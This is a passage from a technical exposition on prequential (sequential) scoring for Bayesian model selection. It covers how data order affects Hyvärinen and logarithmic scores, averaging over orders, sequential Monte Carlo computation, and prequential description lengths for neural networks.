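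The position of the 2.5 affects the Hyvärinen score because the forecasts become narrower as data accumulate. Hans and Peruggia point out that this score divides the squared error by the square of the forecast variance, while the logarithmic score divides it by the variance itself. The Hyvärinen error terms sum to 6.25/1.5² = 2.78 when the 2.5 comes last and 6.25/2² + 1.56/1.5² = 2.26 when it comes earlier. For the logarithmic score, the corresponding sums, 6.25/1.5 and 6.25/2 + 1.56/1.5, are both 4.17. Half of that, 2.083, is the part of the logarithmic score that depends on the data, and it is the same in every order.

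Even the total logarithmic score depends on the order of the data if the forecasts do not come from an exchangeable joint distribution of the scored quantities. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives the example of a classification model that describes both the features and the class of each case, but is scored only on its class forecasts. The total penalty for features and classes together is the same in any order, but the part due to the classes varies with the order. In *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021), the forecasts come from a fast recursive update that gives up exchangeability, so their total logarithmic penalty also changes with the order.

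### How large the effect is

In the running example, the zero-mean model leads by

2 − nx̄² + (2 − W₂²)/2 + (2 − W₃²)/3 + … + (2 − Wₙ²)/n,

where Wᵢ is again the scaled forecast error for observation i. Reordering the data leaves nx̄² alone, so it changes only the sum W₂²/2 + … + Wₙ²/n. Each Wᵢ² has variance 2, so the variance of this sum is 2 × (1/4 + 1/9 + …), which stays below 1.3 however many observations there are. If the true mean is zero, the average lead meanwhile grows like log n.

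Some of that variance comes from differences between datasets, not from the order of the data. Averaged over all orders of one dataset, Wᵢ² equals the sample variance s² at every position. Removing the variation in s² leaves the effect of order alone, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5 with 10 observations, 1.0 with 100 and 1.1 with 1,000. The effect of order levels off as the dataset grows, while the lead keeps growing.

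The order of the data can change which model wins only when the models' scores are nearly equal. If the true mean is zero, one model's lead, averaged over all orders, is within one standard deviation of zero in about 1.5 per cent of datasets of 100 observations and 0.5 per cent of datasets of 1,000. The share is much higher when the true mean is close to the smallest value the score can detect, at about 13 per cent for a mean of 0.3 and 100 observations and about 15 per cent for a mean of 0.1 and 1,000 observations. With a mean of 0.3 and 1,000 observations, the order almost never matters.

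For other models, Shao and colleagues argue that the order matters less in large samples because each score, divided by n, tends to a limit that does not depend on the order. This helps when one model is closer to the truth, but not when both are true, because the limits are then equal.

The calculation also assumes that the order has nothing to do with the values. *Consistency of a recursive estimate of mixing distributions* (Tokdar, Martin and Ghosh, 2009) mentions statisticians who arranged their observations by size for a different sequential method. Sorting would distort a model comparison. With 100 observations from N(0, 1) in random order, the zero-mean model leads by 5.2 on average. Its lead grows to about 8 if the observations nearest zero come first, but it trails by about 3 if the most extreme come first, because the free-mean model's forecasts are still wide when the large values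 arrive. If the data have no natural order, the analyst should therefore fix one before looking at the values or draw one at random.

### Averaging over orders

Analysts can remove the dependence on order by averaging the prequential score over all n! orders. The table of orderings that Fong and Holmes used for the marginal likelihood shows what this average is. Under scores other than the logarithmic one, the rows no longer have equal totals, but each column still averages to a cross-validation score, because the forecasts of an exchangeable model depend on which observations came before and not on their sequence. For any one-step score,

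average prequential score = CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ,

where CVₚ is the leave-p-out cross-validation score under that rule.

In the three-point example, CV₃ is 0 because the flat density scores 0. Training on one observation gives CV₂ = 0.0417 and training on two gives CV₁ = 0.0556, so the score averaged over orders is the sum, 0.0972. The batch Hyvärinen score is a leave-one-out score, so it equals 3 × CV₁ = 0.167. Averaging over orders counts each training size once, whereas batch scoring counts only the largest, n times, which is why only the average keeps the growing penalty.

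For the free-mean model we can work out the average exactly. Writing Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, it is (s² − 2)(n − Hₙ), compared with (s² − 2)(n − 1) for the batch score. The free-mean model then wins when

nx̄² > 2Hₙ − (Hₙ − 1)s²,

which is close to Hₙ + 1 when s² is near 1. The table compares this rule with scoring in a single order when the true mean is zero.

| Observations | Average lead of the zero-mean model | Variance of the lead, one order | Variance of the lead, all orders averaged | Error rate, one order | Error rate, all orders averaged |
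|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Averaging the score over orderings of the data leaves the expected lead unchanged and reduces its variance, but not below 2, the variance of nx̄². The gain in accuracy is modest. A stronger reason to average is that two analysts with the same data then get the same answer.

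Averaging the score over orders preserves consistency in the running example. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, every order is equally likely, so the averaged score is the expected score given the observed values but not their order. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, taking this expectation leaves the mean unchanged and cannot increase the variance. The consistency proof used only the mean and variance of the lead, so it also covers the averaged score.

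Tokdar and colleagues used the same argument for predictive recursion, an algorithm that processes observations one at a time to estimate how a population divides into hidden groups. They proved that averaging over orders cannot raise the expected error and that the averaged estimate converges to the truth in probability. For a single order, they had proved convergence with probability one, which is stronger. Their theorems concern estimates of a distribution, so they support averaging scores only by analogy.

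*Fast Semiparametric Density Regression with Weight-localized Predictive Recursion* (2026) extends the algorithm to regression, but its consistency theorem does not cover a scale parameter that the analyst chooses by maximising the resulting likelihood. Even when an averaged estimate is consistent, a choice that relies on it needs its own proof.

Computing the totals for all n! orders is infeasible for more than a handful of observations, unless a formula like the one above exists. The usual substitute is to draw M orders at random and average their totals, which takes M times as much computation as using one order. *Fast Semiparametric Density Regression* reports stable results with 20 or 30 orders, and *Martingale posterior distributions* found 10 sufficient for its forecasts and their total logarithmic penalty.

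Those numbers do not transfer directly to model selection, because the number of orders needed depends on how close the models are. With 100 observations in the running example, the average over M random orders differs from the average over all orders by about 1/√M, or 0.3 for 10 orders. That error is negligible if one model leads by 5, but if the lead is 0.2, the analyst needs about 100 orders to be reasonably sure which model is ahead. The analyst should also use the same orders for every model to avoid adding noise to the differences between them.

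Fong and Holmes describe another estimate for scores that lack the chain rule. The analyst draws a training size at random, draws a training set of that size, scores all the remaining observations and repeats. Each draw requires fitting one model instead of n successive ones, but it gives a noisier estimate than a complete order does because it uses only one training size.

For model scores, the spread across orders understates the uncertainty about the choice. With 100 observations and a true mean of zero, the variance of the lead is about 0.9 across orders of one dataset but 3.3 across datasets. Most of the difference comes from nx̄², which is the same in every order. *Permutation-based uncertainty quantification about a mixing distribution* (2019) does use the variation between random orders to judge how uncertain an estimate is, but for predictive recursion.

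### Time series and spatial data

Averaging over shuffled data does not work for time series, where the order carries information. Suppose each value is half the previous one plus noise of variance 1. The values then have variance 4/3, and a rival model could treat them as independent draws from N(0, 4/3). In the true order, the correct model averages −1 per observation under the Hyvärinen score, where lower is better, and the rival averages −0.75. Shuffling destroys the link between neighbours, so the correct model forecasts from an unrelated value and averages −0.33, while the rival still averages −0.75. Averaging over shuffled series would select the wrong model, by a total margin that grows in proportion to n.

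A time series does not need this remedy either, because its forecasts have one natural order. The prequential score in that order measures how well the model would have forecast as the data arrived.

Spatial data are an intermediate case. Shao and colleagues list them among data without a natural order, but measurements at neighbouring sites depend on one another. The analyst can reorder the sites as long as each measurement stays with its location. The identity with cross-validation still holds, because each forecast depends only on which sites the model has already used. The proof that averaging preserves consistency does not apply, because it assumes independent draws.

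### The first forecasts

The order of the data matters mostly at the start. In the running example, observations 2 to 10 account for 85 per cent of the variance of the order-dependent sum, however long the dataset. One obvious response is to leave out the early forecasts. Shao and colleagues start the score at the first observation for which the posterior is proper. Dawid and Musio note that every model must then start at the same point, the first observation that the largest model can forecast, and warn that this may discard relevant information.

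Leaving out early forecasts also makes the order matter more. In the three-point example, dropping the first observation for both models reverses the choice in two of the three orders. The free-mean model now wins by 1.81 when the 2.5 comes last and loses by 3.92 when it comes first. It still wins by 2.33 when the 2.5 comes second. Even the zero-mean model's total now depends on the order, because the order determines which observation the analyst drops. In general, skipping the first m observations adds m × (their mean)² to the order-dependent part of the lead. When the true mean is zero, this term has variance 2 for any m, more than the total variance of 1.3 that the analyst hoped to reduce.

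Dawid and Musio's remedy is to give the opening observations a batch score, as the examples here do with the first observation. This restores the information and cancels the extra term. They propose a block just long enough for the largest model, but the same calculation works for any length m. The zero-mean model's lead becomes

2 − nx̄² + (2 − Wₘ₊₁²)/(m + 1) + … + (2 − Wₙ²)/n.

A longer block makes the order matter less but weakens the penalty for an unnecessary parameter. With 100 observations and a block of 10, the variance of the order-dependent part falls from 1.27 to 0.17. But when the true mean is zero, the simpler model's average lead falls from 5.2 to 3.3, and the error rate rises from 1.8 to about 4 per cent. Selection is still consistent for any fixed block length m, because the sum still grows like log n. If the block grows to cover all the data, the score becomes the batch score,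 which is inconsistent.

The opening block needs more care when the noise variance is unknown. Dawid and Musio suggest the same remedy, with the batch score −(ν − 4)/σ̂², where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Suppose the first two observations are 0.5 and 0.6. The free-mean model has one degree of freedom and a variance estimate of 0.005, so its opening score is 600, while the zero-mean model scores 6.6. A gap that large could decide the comparison for a very long time, only because two early observations happened to be close. The opening score has a finite variance only if the block leaves the largest model at least five degrees of freedom.

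### Training before scoring

Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor trains on the smallest set of observations that makes the improper prior proper, which is one observation for the free-mean model, and averages over every choice of this set. In the three-point example, training on a zero gives a Bayes factor of 1.64 in favour of the free mean, and training on the 2.5 gives 0.07. The ordinary mean of the three values is 1.11, which favours the free mean, but their geometric mean is 0.58, which favours the zero mean. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the choice of average can then decide which model is favoured, as Robert objected.

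Mattei traces O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor to the same idea of training on part of the data. The fractional Bayes factor trains on the whole dataset's likelihood raised to a small power, so there are no training samples to average over. With a power of 1/3, which corresponds to one observation out of three, it favours the free mean by 1.16 to 1.

*Sequentially normalised least squares* uses no priors. In *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*, Rissanen, Roos and Myllymäki fit a regression to the first i observations, including the newest, and measure how far the newest lies from the fitted line. This error equals the forecast error multiplied by 1/k², where k²σ² is the variance of the Bayesian forecast. Because the fit has already used the outcome, the error is not itself a forecast error, so they build a density for the newest observation from it and rescale that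 density to integrate to one.

When the noise variance σ² is known, the forecast is normal, with the usual centre and variance k⁴σ². For the free mean, the variances for the second, third and fourth observations are 4, 2.25 and 1.78, compared with 2, 1.5 and 1.33 for the Bayesian forecasts. When σ² is unknown, the forecasts are heavy-tailed and exist only from observation p + 2 onwards, where p is the number of coefficients. Rissanen and colleagues assign the earlier observations a fixed density and ignore it when comparing models. Models with different numbers of coefficients start forecasting at different observations, so a fair comparison should score them all from the first observation that the largest model can forecast.

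The analyst does not have to set a prior width or any other constant. For large n, the method's explicit penalty is (k + ½) log n. The errors it measures are smaller than those of an ordinary fit, which offsets about (k/2) log n of this penalty and leaves ½(k + 1) log n, the same as BIC. The result still depends on the order of the data. With known variance 1, the data-dependent part of the method's logarithmic penalty is exactly half the corresponding part of the Hyvärinen score. In the three-point example, this part is 1.39 when the 2.5 comes last and 1.13 otherwise.

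Fong and Holmes drop the terms with the smallest training sets from their cross-validation identity. They suggest training on 10 or 50 per cent of the data before any scoring, or on at most ten observations per parameter. The remaining score, CV₁ + … + CV_P, equals the logarithmic penalty for predicting P observations together from the other n − P, averaged over all training sets of that size. This is the logarithm of a geometric intrinsic Bayes factor, with a training set larger than the minimum. The order of the data does not matter, because the average covers every possible training set.

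They tested this on the polynomial regressions described earlier, with 100 observations, a true relationship that is a line with slope 0.5, and a known noise variance of 1. The table gives the penalties under a prior variance of 10,000 for the slope and the quadratic coefficient, with the trained scores scaled up to 100 observations. Lower values are better.

| Model | Minus log marginal likelihood | Train on 10% | Train on 50% | Train on 90% |
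|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 158.82 | 153.80 | 153.21 | 153.06 |
| Line | 160.81 | 150.91 | 149.68 | 149.35 |
| Quadratic | 166.93 | 152.30 | 150.08 | 149.53 |

The marginal likelihood wrongly selects the constant, but all three trained scores select the line. When Fong and Holmes reduced the prior variance to 1, the line's trained scores changed by at most 0.14, while its marginal likelihood changed by 4.55 on the log scale. In their diabetes data, the measure of family history improved the trained score by 1.50 under the default prior and by 1.36 under the wider one, so the evidence for it remained in the trained score after disappearing from the marginal likelihood.

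The polynomial experiment uses a single dataset, so it cannot show how often the trained score favours the right model. The table also suggests a drawback to using a larger training share. As the share rises, the line's lead over the quadratic falls from 1.39 to 0.40 and then 0.18, because the dropped terms are the ones that penalise extra parameters most.

Fong and Holmes estimated each trained score from a million random splits, but they warn that such averages may be unstable and suggest a median or a trimmed mean instead. If half of the observations are ones and half are zeros, a split that puts almost all the zeros into the training set makes the model nearly certain of a zero, so it forecasts the ones very badly. With a uniform prior the danger is small. For ten zeros and ten ones, the most extreme split gives a total log loss of 12.8, compared with 7.2 for an even split, and it occurs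 about once in 92,000 draws. The danger would be greater with a model that becomes certain more quickly.

The more serious cost is consistency. In the running example with a flat prior, training on t of the n observations makes the free-mean model win when

nx̄² > s² + log(n/t) × n/(n − t).

If t is a fixed share of n, the right-hand side does not grow. When the true mean is zero, the trained score then wrongly selects the free-mean model in about 6 per cent of large samples if it trains on 10 per cent of the data, 12 per cent if it trains on half and 15 per cent if it trains on 90 per cent. These rates are lower than the 8, 21 and 35 per cent from scoring the data in a single order with a late start, but they do not fall as the sample grows. Only the rule that caps training at ten observations per parameter is consistent here. With 10,000 observations, it trains the free-mean model on ten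 of them and has an error rate of about 0.5 per cent.

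## How is the sequential score computed, and what does it cost?

In the running example, the prequential score takes almost no computation because every posterior has a formula. Most models have no such formula, so analysts represent the posterior by random draws of θ, usually from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of the parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. A batch Hyvärinen score needs only one MCMC run on the full dataset, but a prequential score needs the posterior after every observation. If the time a run takes is proportional to the number of observations it uses, refitting after each of 1,000 observations takes about 500 times as long as fitting once to all of them.

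Under the logarithmic score, the chain rule lets the analyst estimate the marginal likelihood directly, without computing the individual forecasts. The Hyvärinen score has no chain rule, so the analyst has to compute the successive posteriors.

### Turning derivatives into averages

The Hyvärinen score uses derivatives of the log of the one-step-ahead density q, which is itself an integral over θ. Dawid and Musio give an identity that avoids differentiating an estimated integral. Write a for the slope of log p(x | θ) at the new observation x, and b for its second derivative. Both are usually easy to compute for any given θ. Differentiating the integral for q(x) and dividing by q(x) gives

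(log q)′ = E[a],

where E is the average over the posterior that already includes x. Differentiating again gives

(log q)″ = E[b] + variance of a,

and putting the two together gives

score = 2 E[b + a²] − (E[a])².

In the free-mean model, a = θ − x and b = −1. The second of the three made-up observations is x₂ = −0.3, and the posterior after two observations is N(0.1, 0.5). Then E[a] = 0.4 and E[a²] = 0.66, so the score is 2 × (−1 + 0.66) − 0.4² = −0.84, as before.

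If the observations are independent given θ, the analyst can compute the batch score by applying the same identity to each observation with the final posterior and summing the results. This requires only one set of draws from that posterior. For the three observations, the final posterior is N(0.4, 1/3) and the total is −3.14, as before.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids starting afresh for each posterior. It carries a population of parameter values, called particles, from one posterior to the next.

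1. Draw the particles from the prior and give them equal weights. If the prior is improper, draw them from an approximation to the first proper posterior.
2. When an observation arrives, multiply each particle's weight by the density that its θ gives to that observation.
3. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, draw a new population from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and make the weights equal again. The usual trigger is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falling below a threshold such as half the number of particles.
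4. Resampling leaves many identical copies, so move each particle by an MCMC step that leaves the current posterior unchanged.

Suppose three particles, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, represent the free-mean posterior after the first observation, 0.5. The next observation is −0.3, and its densities under the three particles are 0.39, 0.29 and 0.08. The particles' normalized weights become 0.51, 0.38 and 0.10, and the effective sample size falls from 3 to 2.4. The average of the three densities, 0.253, estimates the one-step-ahead density at −0.3, whose exact value is 0.240. The logarithmic penalty is therefore 1.37, compared with an exact value of 1.43. Putting the reweighted particles into the identity gives a Hyvärinen score of −0.95, compared with an exact value of −0.84. Real applications use a thousand particles or more, but still get both scores from a single run.

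Reweighting uses only the newest observation, while moving a particle requires reprocessing all the data so far. Moves become rarer, though, because each new observation changes the posterior less. Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011) argue in *SMC^2* that, under simplifying assumptions, resampling is needed only each time the data have grown by a constant factor. If that factor is two and each move takes one MCMC step, the moves for 1,000 observations process 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 observations per particle. With reweighting included, the whole run takes about as much computation as two passes through the data.

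Shao and colleagues found that the Hyvärinen estimate tends to have a larger relative variance than the estimate of the log marginal likelihood. They explain informally that the marginal likelihood averages the density of the new observation, which often has an upper limit as θ varies, whereas the Hyvärinen score averages derivatives of the log density, which can grow without limit. A few extreme particles can therefore have a large effect on the Hyvärinen estimate. Using more particles reduces the error, which matters most when comparing nested models that both contain the truth, because the score difference between them grows only like log n.

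### Models with hidden states

In a state-space model, even with θ fixed, computing the density of the next observation requires integrating over the hidden state. A *particle filter* estimates this integral using a second population, made up of possible hidden states. It moves each state forward according to the model, weights it by the density of the new observation given that state, and resamples. The average weight before resampling is the estimate of the integral.

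SMC², the algorithm of Chopin and colleagues, attaches a separate particle filter to each θ-particle. They prove that the θ-particles still target the exact posterior for any number of state particles, even though each weight is only an estimate. Dawid and Musio's identity also applies here, with the derivatives a and b computed from the density of the observation given its hidden state, and the averages taken over both θ and the state.

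Moving a θ-particle now means running a new filter through all the data so far. The number of state particles also has to grow roughly in proportion to the data, or the algorithm rejects almost every proposed move. SMC² doubles that number whenever the acceptance rate falls too low. Its total computation grows like n². *Sequential Bayesian Learning for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2023) describes the main alternative, particle MCMC, as a batch method that has to start again when new data arrive. Restarting it after every observation would make the total computation grow like n³.

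Some filters take less computation, but they can fail on long series. Chopin and colleagues simulated 1,000 daily asset returns and tried a filter that treats θ as part of the hidden state and never updates it. By about the 700th return, all 100,000 particles had the same value of θ. A variant that adds random jitter to θ took about as long as SMC² but gave biased estimates of the marginal likelihood, with a large error where the volatility jumped.

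### Share prices and kangaroos

Shao and colleagues ran SMC² 15 times on the 1,000 simulated returns from the volatility comparison described earlier, with 1,024 θ-particles and at least 128 state particles for each. Dawid and Musio's identity was not available here because the slope of the log density can have an infinite average. Given the volatility V, the slope is minus the return's deviation from its mean, divided by V, and V can come close to zero.

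Shao and colleagues instead simulated 1,024 possible next returns from the forecast, smoothed them into a density curve and differentiated the curve. This adds an error that depends on the width of the smoothing. Both scores still selected the true, smaller model. They suggest using more particles when a series contains extreme returns. Each run took about five hours.

Each run of the kangaroo comparison took about an hour with 16,384 θ-particles, even though the data had only 41 pairs of counts. For counts, the score uses differences instead of derivatives, so the particles must estimate the forecast probabilities of the observed count and the two counts on either side of it.

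The prior on the growth rate was uniform from −10 to 10. Widening it to −100 to 100 cut the prior density at every plausible rate tenfold, which explains the fall in the growth model's marginal likelihood. The Bayes factor already favored the plain random walk, so the wider prior did not change the selected model. But narrowing the prior to −1 to 1 would have raised the growth model's marginal likelihood about tenfold, if the data support only rates in that range.

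### Reusing an old posterior

Analysts who fit time-series models by ordinary MCMC can avoid most of the refits. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, fit the model to the first part of the series and reuse the posterior draws for later forecasts. They weight each draw by the density it gives to the observations that have arrived since the fit. As more observations arrive, a few draws come to hold most of the weight. The algorithm refits the model only when Pareto k, a measure of how heavy the tail of the weights is, exceeds 0.7.

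In simulated series of 200 observations, the algorithm refitted the model at no more than 3 per cent of the observations. The table shows the summed logarithmic penalties for two real series, where lower is better.

| Series | Forecasts | Refits | Exact total | Approximate total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level of Lake Huron | 78 | 3 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
| Cherry blossom dates in Japan | 727 | 6 | 2,345.7 | 2,344.9 | 2,340.3 |

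Leave-one-out makes both models look better than they are, because it uses later observations to forecast earlier ones. The approximation was 25 to 100 times faster than exact refitting. Its error of 0.8 for the cherry blossoms is tiny compared with the total, but an error of that size could matter when two nested models have close scores. In the running example with a zero mean, for instance, the log Bayes factor favours the smaller model by only 1.8 on average after 100 observations.

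The method also starts scoring late. For Lake Huron, Bürkner and colleagues started at the 21st of 98 observations. In the running example with τ = 1, starting there would reduce the logarithmic penalty for an unnecessary mean parameter from about 2.3 to 0.8.

Their code accepts any score that adds up over observations, so the method could also compute the Hyvärinen score. The weights would then have to include the observation being scored, because Dawid and Musio's identity uses the posterior after that observation.

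### Models too large to refit

Training a large neural network takes a lot of computation, so retraining it for each of 50,000 images is infeasible. Researchers still compute prequential scores for networks, usually as *description lengths*, which are total logarithmic penalties in bits. A description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the images.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) retrained their networks only when the data had doubled. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images in ten classes, they trained on the first 10 images, then 20, then 40, and so on up to 40,960. Each trained network forecast all the labels up to the next retraining. The 13 training sets add up to about 82,000 images, so the procedure takes little more computation than training once or twice on the full data.

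Guessing uniformly among the ten classes would take 166 kilobits. The best network, scored prequentially, took 45.3. A variational method, which approximates the Bayesian marginal likelihood in one calculation on all the data, took 89.0. Under the logarithmic score, the prequential score and the marginal likelihood agree only when both are exact and use the same model. Blier and Ollivier trained their prequential networks by standard methods rather than by Bayes's rule, and they could not tell how much of the gap came from the variational approximation.

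Retraining in blocks means that forecasts use older data than necessary. In the running example, if the true mean is zero and the cruder forecaster, which predicts N(x̄, 1), updates x̄ only when the data double, its total excess penalty after 1,024 observations averages 5.0, compared with 3.75 if it updates after every observation. In the long run, the penalty is 44 per cent larger, so a small nonzero mean takes longer to detect. The variance of the total also grows with each doubling instead of staying bounded. Selection is still consistent, because the average total grows faster than its standard deviation.

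Using blocks does not prevent slow starts either. Blier and Ollivier's best network forecast better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its cumulative score stayed worse until about 5,000. Letting the forecaster switch between networks, as van Erven and colleagues proposed, cut the description length from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits.

Continuing to train the same network on each larger block takes less computation than training from scratch, but the resulting network often generalises worse. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) prefer a method that never restarts training. It scores each small batch of new examples, trains on that batch, and then trains on a sample of earlier examples so that the network does not forget them. To avoid holding all the earlier data in memory, the program reads the stored sequence from several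 positions at once and occasionally moves one of these positions back to the beginning. For a given amount of computation, this method gave the shortest description lengths on their image datasets, except on CIFAR-100 with large computing budgets.

The score depends on the training procedure as well as the network, because changing the learning rate, random seed or order of the data changes the forecasts. Averaging over several orders would multiply the computation by the number of orders.

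*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) still uses block-wise retraining because exact scoring would require training from scratch for every new sample. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation. It sums the losses from an ordinary training run, which gives a prequential score because each batch is scored before the network trains on it. Subtracting the final network's loss on the same data from this sum gives what the paper describes as a crude estimate of the information stored in the network.

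Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the prequential regret. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, its expected value is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation with the gap between training and test performance exceeded 0.9. They use the score to measure one network's complexity, not to choose between models.

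An experiment by Bornschein and colleagues shows why approximations need care at the start of the data. They made 100,000 images by overlaying three handwritten digits, one red, one green and one blue, and labelled each image with the red digit. One network received only the red channel, another red and green, and a third all three. After training on plenty of data, the networks performed almost equally well on held-out images, so a conventional test gave no clear reason to prefer any of them. The red-only network's prequential score was better by about 300 natural-log units, far more than the 3.9 units needed to specify the best of the 50 training settings they tried. Most of that lead came from the first 2,000 images, so an analyst who began scoring after them would have missed it.
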